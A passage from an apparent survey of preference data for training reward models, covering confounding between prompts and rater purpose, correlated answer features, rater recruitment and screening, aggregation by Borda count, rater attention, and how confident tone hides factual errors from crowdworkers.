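
Prompts that raters write themselves can confound a comparison, as the example of medical experts and their jargon showed. The confounding is stronger when prompts are more closely linked to their writers' characteristics. To look for such links, Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and related each topic to the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations were statistically significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

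These links were real, but there was still plenty of overlap. Kirk and colleagues also examined small clusters of nearly identical prompts. In 84% of them, the prompt writers were at least as diverse as a random sample. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people contributed to a cluster of prompts about whether God exists. Researchers can use such clusters to compare how different people judged answers to the same question, although those people did not all see the same answers.

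A rater's purpose can be a much stronger confounder than demographics. In HH-RLHF, it completely determines the type of prompt. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models on only one half of the data, the models scored far below chance (about 50%) on the other half, which means they chose the answer raters had rejected more often than the one raters preferred.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to measure the effects of different degrees of confounding, from none to complete. They started from a version of the dataset to which other researchers had added artificial labels, so that every pair of answers had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They could then build training sets in which the rater's purpose matched the type of prompt in between 50% of cases, where the two are unrelated, and 100%, as in the original data. Each set had 30,000 comparisons, half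 for each purpose.

All three kinds of reward model received the rater's purpose as an input. The basic model added the purpose to a numerical representation of the text. A "multihead" model learned one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each purpose. An "adversarial" model included a second network trained to predict the purpose from the shared representation, and its training discouraged representations that made this prediction easy, to stop the model from treating the type of prompt as a reason for the verdict.

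| Training prompts that match the rater's purpose | Basic: matched / mismatched | Multihead: matched / mismatched | Adversarial: matched / mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 62.9% | 66.3% / 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% / 58.4% | 67.2% / 60.6% | 67.6% / 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% / 55.9% | 67.9% / 56.3% | 68.4% / 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% / 54.9% | 67.9% / 53.8% | 68.4% / 53.5% |

The figures are accuracies on new comparisons. In "matched" comparisons, the prompt is the usual type for the rater's purpose. In "mismatched" comparisons, it is the other type, such as a provocation judged for helpfulness. As the confounding increased, the basic model gained about 3 percentage points on matched comparisons and lost 5 on mismatched ones. A developer who tested it only on data from the usual source would have seen an improvement.

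Changing the model helped only when the data had some overlap. With 90% matched prompts, the adversarial model was 3 points better than the basic one on mismatched comparisons, but with 100% it was slightly worse. Replacing a tenth of the matched prompts with mismatched ones raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons from 53.5% to 58.9%, which suggests that reassigning a modest number of prompts can be worthwhile.

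The mismatched verdicts in the experiment were artificial. Real datasets also seldom record why someone wrote a prompt, so a developer might not be able to train any of these models. Expertise could confound comparisons in the same way as purpose, but the experiment tested only purpose, so its results do not show how strongly expertise does so in practice.

### When features of the answers go together

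Even if developers assign every prompt at random, the answers may not let them separate one feature from another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They replaced the original preferences with an artificial rule in which truthfulness counted for a quarter of the reward and following instructions for three quarters. They then drew training sets of 15,000 comparisons with different correlations between the two features.

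Only comparisons in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better provide information about the relative weights. If the differences between answers have a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such comparisons is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

This share is 50% when the correlation ρ is 0 and 14% when it is 0.9. Across all of UltraFeedback, ρ is 0.63, which would make the share about 28%.

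As the correlation between the two features in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new comparisons of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On comparisons where the two features favored different answers, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The gap between the two tests was already 4.8 points when the features were uncorrelated, so some of it has nothing to do with training. But it grew to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9, even though the rule behind the preferences stayed the same.

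### Finding the differences between paired answers

UltraFeedback comes with scores for a few features chosen in advance. A developer who doesn't know which features matter needs a way to discover them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed one and applied it to seven datasets. They write the chance of obtaining a particular comparison as

P(prompt) × P(two answers | prompt) × P(label | prompt and answers).

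The middle term determines the measurable preferences, which are the features on which paired answers differ. The last term contains the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict the label.

They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. They then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs had 32 features, with an average of four active per pair. A feature's sign indicates which answer has more of it.

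To find out what each feature means, Movva and colleagues then gave a language model five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and asked for a short description, such as "uses emojis." A second model, given only the description, judged which answer fitted it better in each of 300 other pairs. They kept the description if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset passed this test.

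The last step relates the features to people's choices with a logistic regression:

log-odds(A chosen) = α + βz + γd,

where z is the value of the feature and d is the difference in length between the answers, in words. If β is positive, people chose answers with the feature more often than length alone would predict. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in the win rate. The first two steps don't use labels at all, so a developer could check which preferences a set of answers can reveal before paying anyone to judge them.

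Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict which answer wins using AUC, the chance that a model scores a random comparison that A won above a random comparison that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. On average, the features' improvement over guessing was 84% as large as that of the full embeddings and 67% as large as that of a reward model trained on the same data. The second figure ranged from 93% in Chatbot Arena to 30% in HH-RLHF, so the features describe Arena's votes much better than HH-RLHF's. The study removed mathematics, coding and similar prompts, so these results apply only to questions without an objectively correct answer.

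### The same instruction with different answers

Movva and colleagues note that PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. For example, some answers about abortion gave substantive information, while others declined to discuss it. In Community Alignment, however, the answers were fairly consistent in style but differed in content, such as whether they gave practical steps or advice about attitudes, and whether they mentioned the environment.

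The raters' preferences reflect these differences. PRISM's raters were 14 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that would not give an opinion on a controversial topic. In Community Alignment, practical steps raised an answer's win rate by 17 points and unconventional suggestions lowered it by 7. Each group could express a preference only about the differences it saw, so these results alone don't show that one group cared about frankness and the other about practicality.

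Movva and colleagues think the contrast probably comes from how the two projects generated answers. PRISM drew them independently from 21 models, some of which refused more often than others. Community Alignment asked a single model for several answers with diverse values. Other differences may also contribute, since the projects recruited different people in different years and PRISM told its models to use no more than 50 words.

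### Opposite preferences about refusals

The datasets differ most clearly on refusals. In Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in the dataset. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons where this feature was strongest and found that one model had usually declined a toxic request while the other had complied. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

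These results need not mean that the two groups had opposite values. In Arena, the people who wanted the content also voted on the answers. HH-RLHF's red-teaming raters also wanted to provoke harmful content, and they chose the more harmful reply, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic then reversed those choices, so the data favour refusals. The preference for refusals therefore shows that raters could recognise a harmful answer, but little about which answer they would have wanted as ordinary users.

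Developers often combine several datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence the policy in unexpected ways. A reward model can learn two conflicting standards if the prompts they apply to look different enough. Bai and colleagues suggest that their preference models may have first recognised whether a prompt was a provocation and then scored the answers accordingly. Their larger models were also less sensitive to the ratio of their two datasets. Scoring answers this way works only as long as the type of prompt predicts which standard applies.

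Movva and colleagues also tested whether the votes against refusals affect what a reward model learns. They reversed up to 1,000 labels on the Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%, the model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects stayed within the margin of error.

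This is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers changed the labels but kept the same prompts and answers. A small part of the data, from releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes, caused much of the model's poor safety performance. Movva and colleagues decided that the preferences recorded in that part should not count, which is a judgement about the target population and its purposes. The test does not show that the voters were mistaken about what they preferred.

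### Features as correlates

Movva and colleagues note that the regression cannot show that a feature caused anyone's choice, and that a reward model can learn the feature either way.

In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Judging from the examples, the raters seem to have rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. When a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer said that sustainability should come first. When a beginner wanted to build a website, the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

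The sampling method may have contributed to this pattern. If a model must give several answers to a question about clothes, each reflecting different values, one answer may raise a value, such as sustainability, that is irrelevant to the question. Sustainability and irrelevance then occur together in the data. A reward model trained on these comparisons might penalise sustainability even in answers to people who ask about it. Movva and colleagues advise developers to guard against this.

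### Answers that share the same values

Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse answers because the usual way of collecting comparisons can miss differences in what people prefer. Developers normally ask the same model the same question several times and rely on randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, to produce different replies. In one of their examples, a user says "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, developers cannot learn this from people's choices.

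To find out how common this is, the researchers compared people with models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who each saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, the researchers had prepared three answers, one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. A fourth answer was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model. The two main scales, used for 70% of the prompts, come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern for economic and physical security ("survival" values) to individual self-expression.

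People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their replies were on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of the people fell. The human figures exclude cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, so they describe preferences among answers designed to express particular values and don't show how many people would be dissatisfied with an ordinary reply.

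Zhang and colleagues then counted how often a set of four replies from the same model included at least one with a given value. On average across models, only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Raising the temperature did not consistently increase these percentages, since different wording can express the same values.

An alternative, negatively correlated sampling, makes an answer less likely to enter a set that already contains a similar one. In practice, a single model wrote all four replies together, following the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," which didn't name any particular value. The share of sets with a reply expressing traditional values rose, but only to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose only to 53%.

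They tested the effect on training with three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples obtained by prompting the same Llama model differently. GPT-4o labelled each comparison by choosing the answer closer to one of the four values. Policies fine-tuned on either of the first two sets were barely more likely than the original model to write answers with the chosen value. Policies fine-tuned on the negatively correlated samples won about 70–90% of comparisons with the original model.

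GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, and every label followed a single value. The experiment therefore tests whether the answers vary enough for a policy to learn from them. It does not test how well a policy would learn the mixed preferences of real people. The methods also trained policies without fitting a separate reward model to the labels, but a reward model would need the same variation in the answers.

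Community Alignment uses this method for its 233,319 comparisons. In the opening turn, raters saw three negatively correlated answers and one default Llama reply. Including a default reply seems sensible because a policy will seldom write unusual answers without special instructions, so the reward model will mostly score ordinary ones.

### Answers from related models

Developers also decide whether to pair answers from the same model, from different versions of it, or from unrelated models. They often pool all these comparisons, which assumes that a given difference in reward splits raters' choices in the same proportion for each kind of pair. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on 1.8 million votes for 129 models in Chatbot Arena.

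The assumption follows from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the results of A against C and of B against C are enough to predict the result of A against B. Choice theorists have long expected such predictions to fail when A and B are nearly identical. A listener comparing two recordings of the same piece can focus on the differences, so the better recording may win by a wide margin. A choice between either recording and a different kind of music depends more on taste.

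Votes in Chatbot Arena show this pattern. Judging by their results against other models, the large version of Llama 3 should have beaten the small one in 60.3% of the votes that were not ties. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the general effect with the equation

log-odds(A preferred to B) = k × (score of A − score of B),

where k is 1 for unrelated models. For versions of the same model, k was 1.37, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.76. It was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

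Voters also called ties more often between related models (44% for versions of the same model, 35% for unrelated models). The size of the effect depends on how researchers treat these ties. For versions of the same model, k falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. Bakshi and colleagues found that k stayed above 1 in every variation they tried, including separate analyses of coding prompts and of English prompts. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar but much less certain estimates.

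The wording of the answers may account for part of the effect. In the 2025 votes, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and once the analysis included wording, the company that made a model added almost nothing. In the 2024 votes, the family relationship still mattered. Xing explains the failures of Bradley–Terry in Arena by saying that voters overlook some differences in quality. If so, majorities should be weaker when answers are hard to tell apart, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

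The effect makes little difference to the leaderboard. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and a correction changed no model's rating by more than 8 points. It could matter more for a reward model if some features vary mainly within one kind of pair. Suppose the correct reward for each of two features is 0.5. The first varies only between answers from versions of the same model, where k is 1.37, and the second only between answers from unrelated models. Answers with the first feature would win 66% of their comparisons, and answers with the second would win 62%. A reward model fitted to the pooled data would give the features rewards of 0.69 and 0.5, and would predict that 55% of people prefer the first feature to the second, when the correct figure is 50%.

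It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Bakshi and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis, because Arena's scores summarise a model's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt. Some of the effect in Arena could come from related models having the same strong and weak subjects. Bakshi and colleagues found some direct evidence in an older dataset of human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. For two summaries from the same policy, k was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. MultiPref should provide a cleaner test, since its design determined how often each pair of models was compared. Its estimate for different sizes of one model was 1.47, but with only one such pair, the interval ran from 0.83 to 2.37.

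## Who does the labelling

Two people can read the same pair of answers and prefer different ones, so what a reward model learns depends partly on whom the developer asks. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Data vendors such as Scale AI usually find, train and pay these raters. Academic researchers often use crowdwork platforms, where people pick short tasks from a list. Public sites such as Chatbot Arena rely on volunteers.

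### Recruitment, screening and pay

The projects that have published details about their labellers recruited very different groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger and more specialised workforce for an NVIDIA dataset.

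| Dataset | Raters | Where they came from | Main conditions for taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Upwork (a freelancing site) and Scale AI | Agreement with OpenAI's researchers, skill with sensitive prompts |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, later Upwork | US residence, a good record on the platform, high output |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific, a platform for research participants | Adults who speak English, with quotas by country |
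| Community Alignment | 3,603 | A data-labelling platform | Training and attention tests |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 | Scale AI and Translated | For specialist tasks, a relevant degree, programming experience or fluency in a language |
| Chatbot Arena | Anyone | Visitors to the site | None |

A few people can label a large dataset, so one person's habits can affect many labels. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, or about 1,500 per rater. The median rater made only 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM.

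Nineteen of InstructGPT's raters answered a voluntary demographic survey. Three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF's raters were also mostly young and well educated, but all lived in the United States and 68% were White.

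To get a broader sample for PRISM, Kirk and colleagues matched groups in the UK and the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 separate studies elsewhere so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Participants earned £9 an hour and received no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

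Community Alignment paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, and staff audited the raters' written explanations for their choices. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each of the five countries. They avoid calling this subset representative because they did not match it on education or region, as they did for their YouGov survey.

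HelpSteer3's raters came from 77 countries and regions, but the mix varied by task. About 57% of those who judged general questions were in the US. Among those who judged programming, 25% were in the US, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Wang and colleagues give no pay rates. Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs, and Translated pays at least the local minimum wage.

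The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's raters tended to choose "better", while Translated's raters, who handled languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts. But the multilingual prompts may have been simpler, which would leave smaller differences between the answers.

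Volunteers and paid raters have different preferences. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, which paid raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. The difference also reflects the task, since Reddit users were voting on one another's comments and the paid raters were judging language models.

### How little developers disclose

Chalkidis searched the public documents on six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions about how developers set goals and collect data. Most of the information about raters came from early reports on InstructGPT, HH-RLHF and Meta's Llama 2. Even for Llama 2, Meta did not report the number of raters or their demographics. It described tests of reading, writing and judgement, but may have given them only to the people who wrote example answers.

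OpenAI published nothing further about its raters with GPT-4 and later models, and Chalkidis found nothing about raters in the reports on Gemma and Qwen. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" for Gemini, but did not specify whether these included preference data. Anthropic's later reports describe the kinds of work its contractors do, but not who they are.

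*HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, is more open about its raters. Almost 89% were aged 18 to 40, which the paper presents as an advantage because young people know current fashions. That argument is reasonable if the target population is fashion-conscious consumers, but weak if it is everyone who uses an image generator. Outsiders can assess it only because the paper reports the raters' ages.

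### Screening for agreement

OpenAI screened candidate labellers for InstructGPT by comparing their flags for sensitive content and their rankings of answers with those of its researchers. It also graded answers they wrote to sensitive prompts and asked them for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The final choice was subjective, but OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement on both flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

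Agreement with researchers is a good test of how careful a candidate labeller is when one answer is clearly better, but when the choice is a matter of taste, it tests whether the candidate shares the researchers' taste. For example, a hypothetical screening test might have 60 comparisons with a clearly better answer and 40 between a cautious answer and a blunt one of equal quality, where the researchers always prefer the cautious one.

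| Candidate | Agrees on clear cases (of 60) | Agrees on matters of taste (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers caution | 57 | 32 | 89% |
| Careful, prefers bluntness | 57 | 8 | 65% |
| Less careful, prefers caution | 45 | 32 | 77% |

A 75% cutoff admits the less careful candidate and rejects the careful one who likes blunt answers. If candidates were evenly split between preferring cautious and blunt answers, cautious answers would win 50% of comparisons with blunt ones before screening and 80% afterwards. Screening would produce this selection ratio of 4 without discarding any labels.

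Epidemiologists face a similar problem, the healthy-worker effect. Seriously ill people are less likely to get a job and more likely to leave one, so a factory's workers can have a lower death rate than the general population even if the work is dangerous. Screening raters is like the hiring part of this effect, and dismissing those who later disagree too often would be like the leaving part. The problem is worse with raters in one respect, because they are selected for agreeing with the researchers who collect their judgments.

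Anthropic did not filter HH-RLHF's raters by agreement, hoping this would make the data more diverse. But it favoured the most prolific raters, which selects for people with the time and patience to do a lot of labelling.

Researchers also disagree with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, found that raters agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The margins of error overlap, but if the same figures held for InstructGPT's test, some of OpenAI's researchers might have missed the 75% cutoff. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed, perhaps because they caught each other's mistakes or settled on a convention.

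A developer may not notice the effects of screening if the people who gave the feedback also evaluate the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this practice "perilous". Good results would show that the model had learned to satisfy those raters, including their idiosyncrasies, but not that it did what the researchers wanted.

### How far preferences differ between groups

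Screening and recruitment matter less if everyone wants roughly the same answers. In Zhang and colleagues' YouGov survey, the two scales of values did not explain differences between countries, despite wide variation within each country. The same scales do explain differences between countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues think everyday prompts about travel or writing may not bring out these divisions.

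People chose the ordinary Llama reply over the other three answers 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An American sample would therefore overstate how much Indians like the ordinary reply. People read the replies in their own languages, so translation could account for part of the gap.

Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of PRISM's 21 models also depended on whose ratings they counted. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 was four places lower among participants in the US, llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

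Other studies have found small effects or none. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements by having ten people per scenario pick the better course of action. Raters from different demographic groups chose actions that displayed a given trait at similar rates. However, most of the raters lived in the US or the UK, and similar rates can hide disagreement, since two groups could each support half of the actions but choose opposite halves.

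*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a study that trained language models to predict how individuals perceive a text, found no relevant association between those perceptions and people's backgrounds. Its review of earlier work suggests that a personal characteristic affects perception most when the text is about that characteristic, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. It also criticises some studies that report a benefit from demographic data, because they did not check whether an anonymous identifier for each rater would have worked as well.

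Individual raters do differ in their preferences. Movva and colleagues used a few of each Community Alignment rater's choices to learn how much weight that person gave certain features, and this improved their predictions of the person's other choices. Together, the studies suggest that age, gender and nationality are often poor guides to what someone will prefer, except on topics closely tied to those traits. A sample with the right demographics can therefore still contain the wrong mix of preferences.

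### Whether reward models side with some groups

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' scores with the opinions of people in PRISM and in OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion surveys. Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the worst reward model to 0.930 for the best, and it varied more between models than between demographic groups. But the models tended to favour the same groups, with a rank correlation across models and groups of 0.67 on OpinionQA. Switching to a better reward model might therefore raise alignment with everyone without changing which groups are favoured.

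*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports a less stable pattern for language models that label content for moderation. For each model, it finds the quarter of human raters whose labels most resemble the model's, then checks which of ten demographic groups are common among them. Misalignment with particular groups appeared across models and tasks, but on one dataset the closest groups differed between models.

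These studies compare finished models with people, so they can't show that the original raters caused the differences. A reward model could also inherit a leaning from the language model it started as, or from the answers in its training data. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines reward models' bias against African American Language, notes that little information is available about who labels most reward datasets. Without that information, researchers cannot check whether a model's bias matches that of its raters.

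### Pooling raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or, in HH-RLHF, the rater's purpose. The paper proves that a reward model trained on enough pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against each alternative. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common in the data and that the model can give each answer any score.

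Suppose raters compare three answers to the question about sleep: a single sentence (A), a paragraph (B) and a long list with headings (C). Some like brevity and rank them A, B, C. The others find the single sentence useless and rank them B, C, A.

| | 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A | 80% rank A, B, C and 20% rank B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 80% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 80% |
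| Prefer B to C | 100% | 100% |
| Borda count of A | 60% | 80% |
| Borda count of B | 70% | 60% |
| Borda count of C | 20% | 10% |

With the 60/40 mix, the reward model ranks B first because everyone prefers B to C, even though most raters prefer A to either alternative. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

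If the developer had left out C, A would have come first with 60% of the votes. A also comes first with the 80/20 mix, as it does whenever its supporters make up more than two thirds of the raters. The ranking therefore depends on both the raters and the answers in the sample.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the 60/40 case, if A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would come first. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people who care about the resulting model might.

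### An unrepresentative sample and a divided population

Suppose the target population is split 60/40 but the raters are split 80/20. With this unrepresentative sample, the developer gets A. Recruiting raters in the population's proportions corrects the sample and produces B, which is the second choice of most of the population.

Better sampling cannot settle whether that is a good outcome. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people consider A the worst of the three. But most people would choose A over B, and it seems arbitrary for the result to depend on C, which nobody ranks first. A developer could also give the two groups different answers instead of picking a single winner.

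Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges and asks its users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to each of the others, who find it annoying. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet it loses 80% of comparisons. This would happen even if the raters were a perfect sample of the chatbot's users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, although they add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

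PRISM contains evidence of both problems. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of participants choosing a favourite model for everyone, then measured how well other people had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model with lower average ratings, and all-male groups tended to make worse choices for everyone else. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of 100 White participants chose at least as well for the whole population but worse for the non-White minority. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four opening answers.

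Developers can at least detect that a dataset contains conflicting standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, with a wider range where raters' standards conflict. In one version of these models, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, 77% for its harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The method detected the mixture without using information about the purpose of any comparison, but it does not identify who disagrees or whose standard should prevail.

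### Experts or a representative sample

The best argument for expert raters is that most people would miss some errors. A representative sample of the public may prefer a program with a hidden bug because its explanation is clearer, and a larger sample would not fix this. Wang and colleagues argue that difficult and multilingual tasks need specialists, and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them in 2025 despite having the strongest language models.

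Direct evidence that specialists give better labels is harder to find. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 beat the best earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two benchmarks, but the dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covered more kinds of task. Its specialists agreed with one another about as much as its generalists did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for programming and 0.896 for general questions. However, the groups judged different material, and Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying labels.

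Expertise matters less on questions with no factual answer, such as whether a reply to a grieving person should mention faith. An expert's preference is then one more opinion, and probably an unusual one if the experts are mostly young graduates or like jargon. Training raters can also make their preferences less representative of other people's. For example, NVIDIA told its programming raters to check that code had enough comments, so a preference for comments in that data partly reflects the instructions.

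Developers could ask specialists whether each answer is correct and ask a sample of users which of the correct answers they prefer. They would need to keep the two judgements separate, because pooling them would make the rater's role another hidden context. Some questions would still need input from both groups. For example, a doctor knows how likely a symptom is to be serious, but patients may reasonably differ over how small a risk they want to hear about.

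## How the conditions of judging affect the label

Even a well-chosen rater can record a choice that they would reverse with more time, a clearer question or a fact they had overlooked. These errors come from the act of judging, not from stable differences between raters. How much they harm a reward model depends less on how common they are than on whether they correlate with some feature of the answers.

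### Random and directional error

Suppose 73% of people would prefer answer A to answer B on reflection, which makes the correct reward gap 1. If one label in ten is reversed, regardless of what the answers contain, A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons and the fitted gap falls to 0.78. A still gets the higher reward, and an even split would stay even.

Suppose people are evenly split between a confident answer and a hedged one of equal quality, and a tenth of those who prefer the hedged answer pick the confident one by mistake. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but the confident answer wins 55% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.20 higher than the hedged one.

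Random error can also distort the reward if it affects one feature more than another. Suppose accuracy and a clear layout each deserve a reward of 1. Raters always notice the layout, but they check the facts only half the time and otherwise guess. When two answers differ only in accuracy, raters prefer the accurate one 62% of the time, so the reward for accuracy falls to 0.47. The model then predicts that 63% of people prefer an inaccurate answer with a clear layout to an accurate answer without one, although raters who always checked the facts would be evenly split.

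### Limited attention

Xing gives a general model of this problem. For any two answers,

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in "deliberative reward", the value a rater would give each answer after considering everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier β measures how well the rater notices that difference. The default η covers influences unrelated to the difference, such as the order of the answers or a liking for a familiar format. The equation is a simplification based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it. When that effort is high, β is low.

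If there is no default, a true gap of 0.1 with β = 1 gives the same 52.5% win rate as a gap of 2 with β = 0.05. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry model assigns both a small difference in reward, although the second might involve a serious error that few raters notice.

More labels can reveal which answer is better, but low attention makes this expensive. To identify the better answer with an error rate of at most α, a developer needs at least

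4(1 − 2α)² / (βΔ)²

labels. For a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 4 labels if β is 1 and 324 if β is 0.1. Even unlimited labels reveal only the product βΔ, not whether the gap is small or the raters inattentive. If there is an unknown default, they may not even reveal which answer is better.

Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In an existing dataset of 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew how much closer one bar was than the other. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference. Some participants' choices also responded up to six times as strongly as others' to the same difference.

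The time a rater takes to choose between two chatbot answers may not reveal a hidden difference between them, such as a false claim in one, because a rater who doesn't notice the claim has no reason to slow down.

### Confident tone and factual errors

Factual errors are often hidden, in Xing's sense, because checking facts takes work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

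In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. They then checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared the error rates they found with those the crowdworkers found.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% |
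| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

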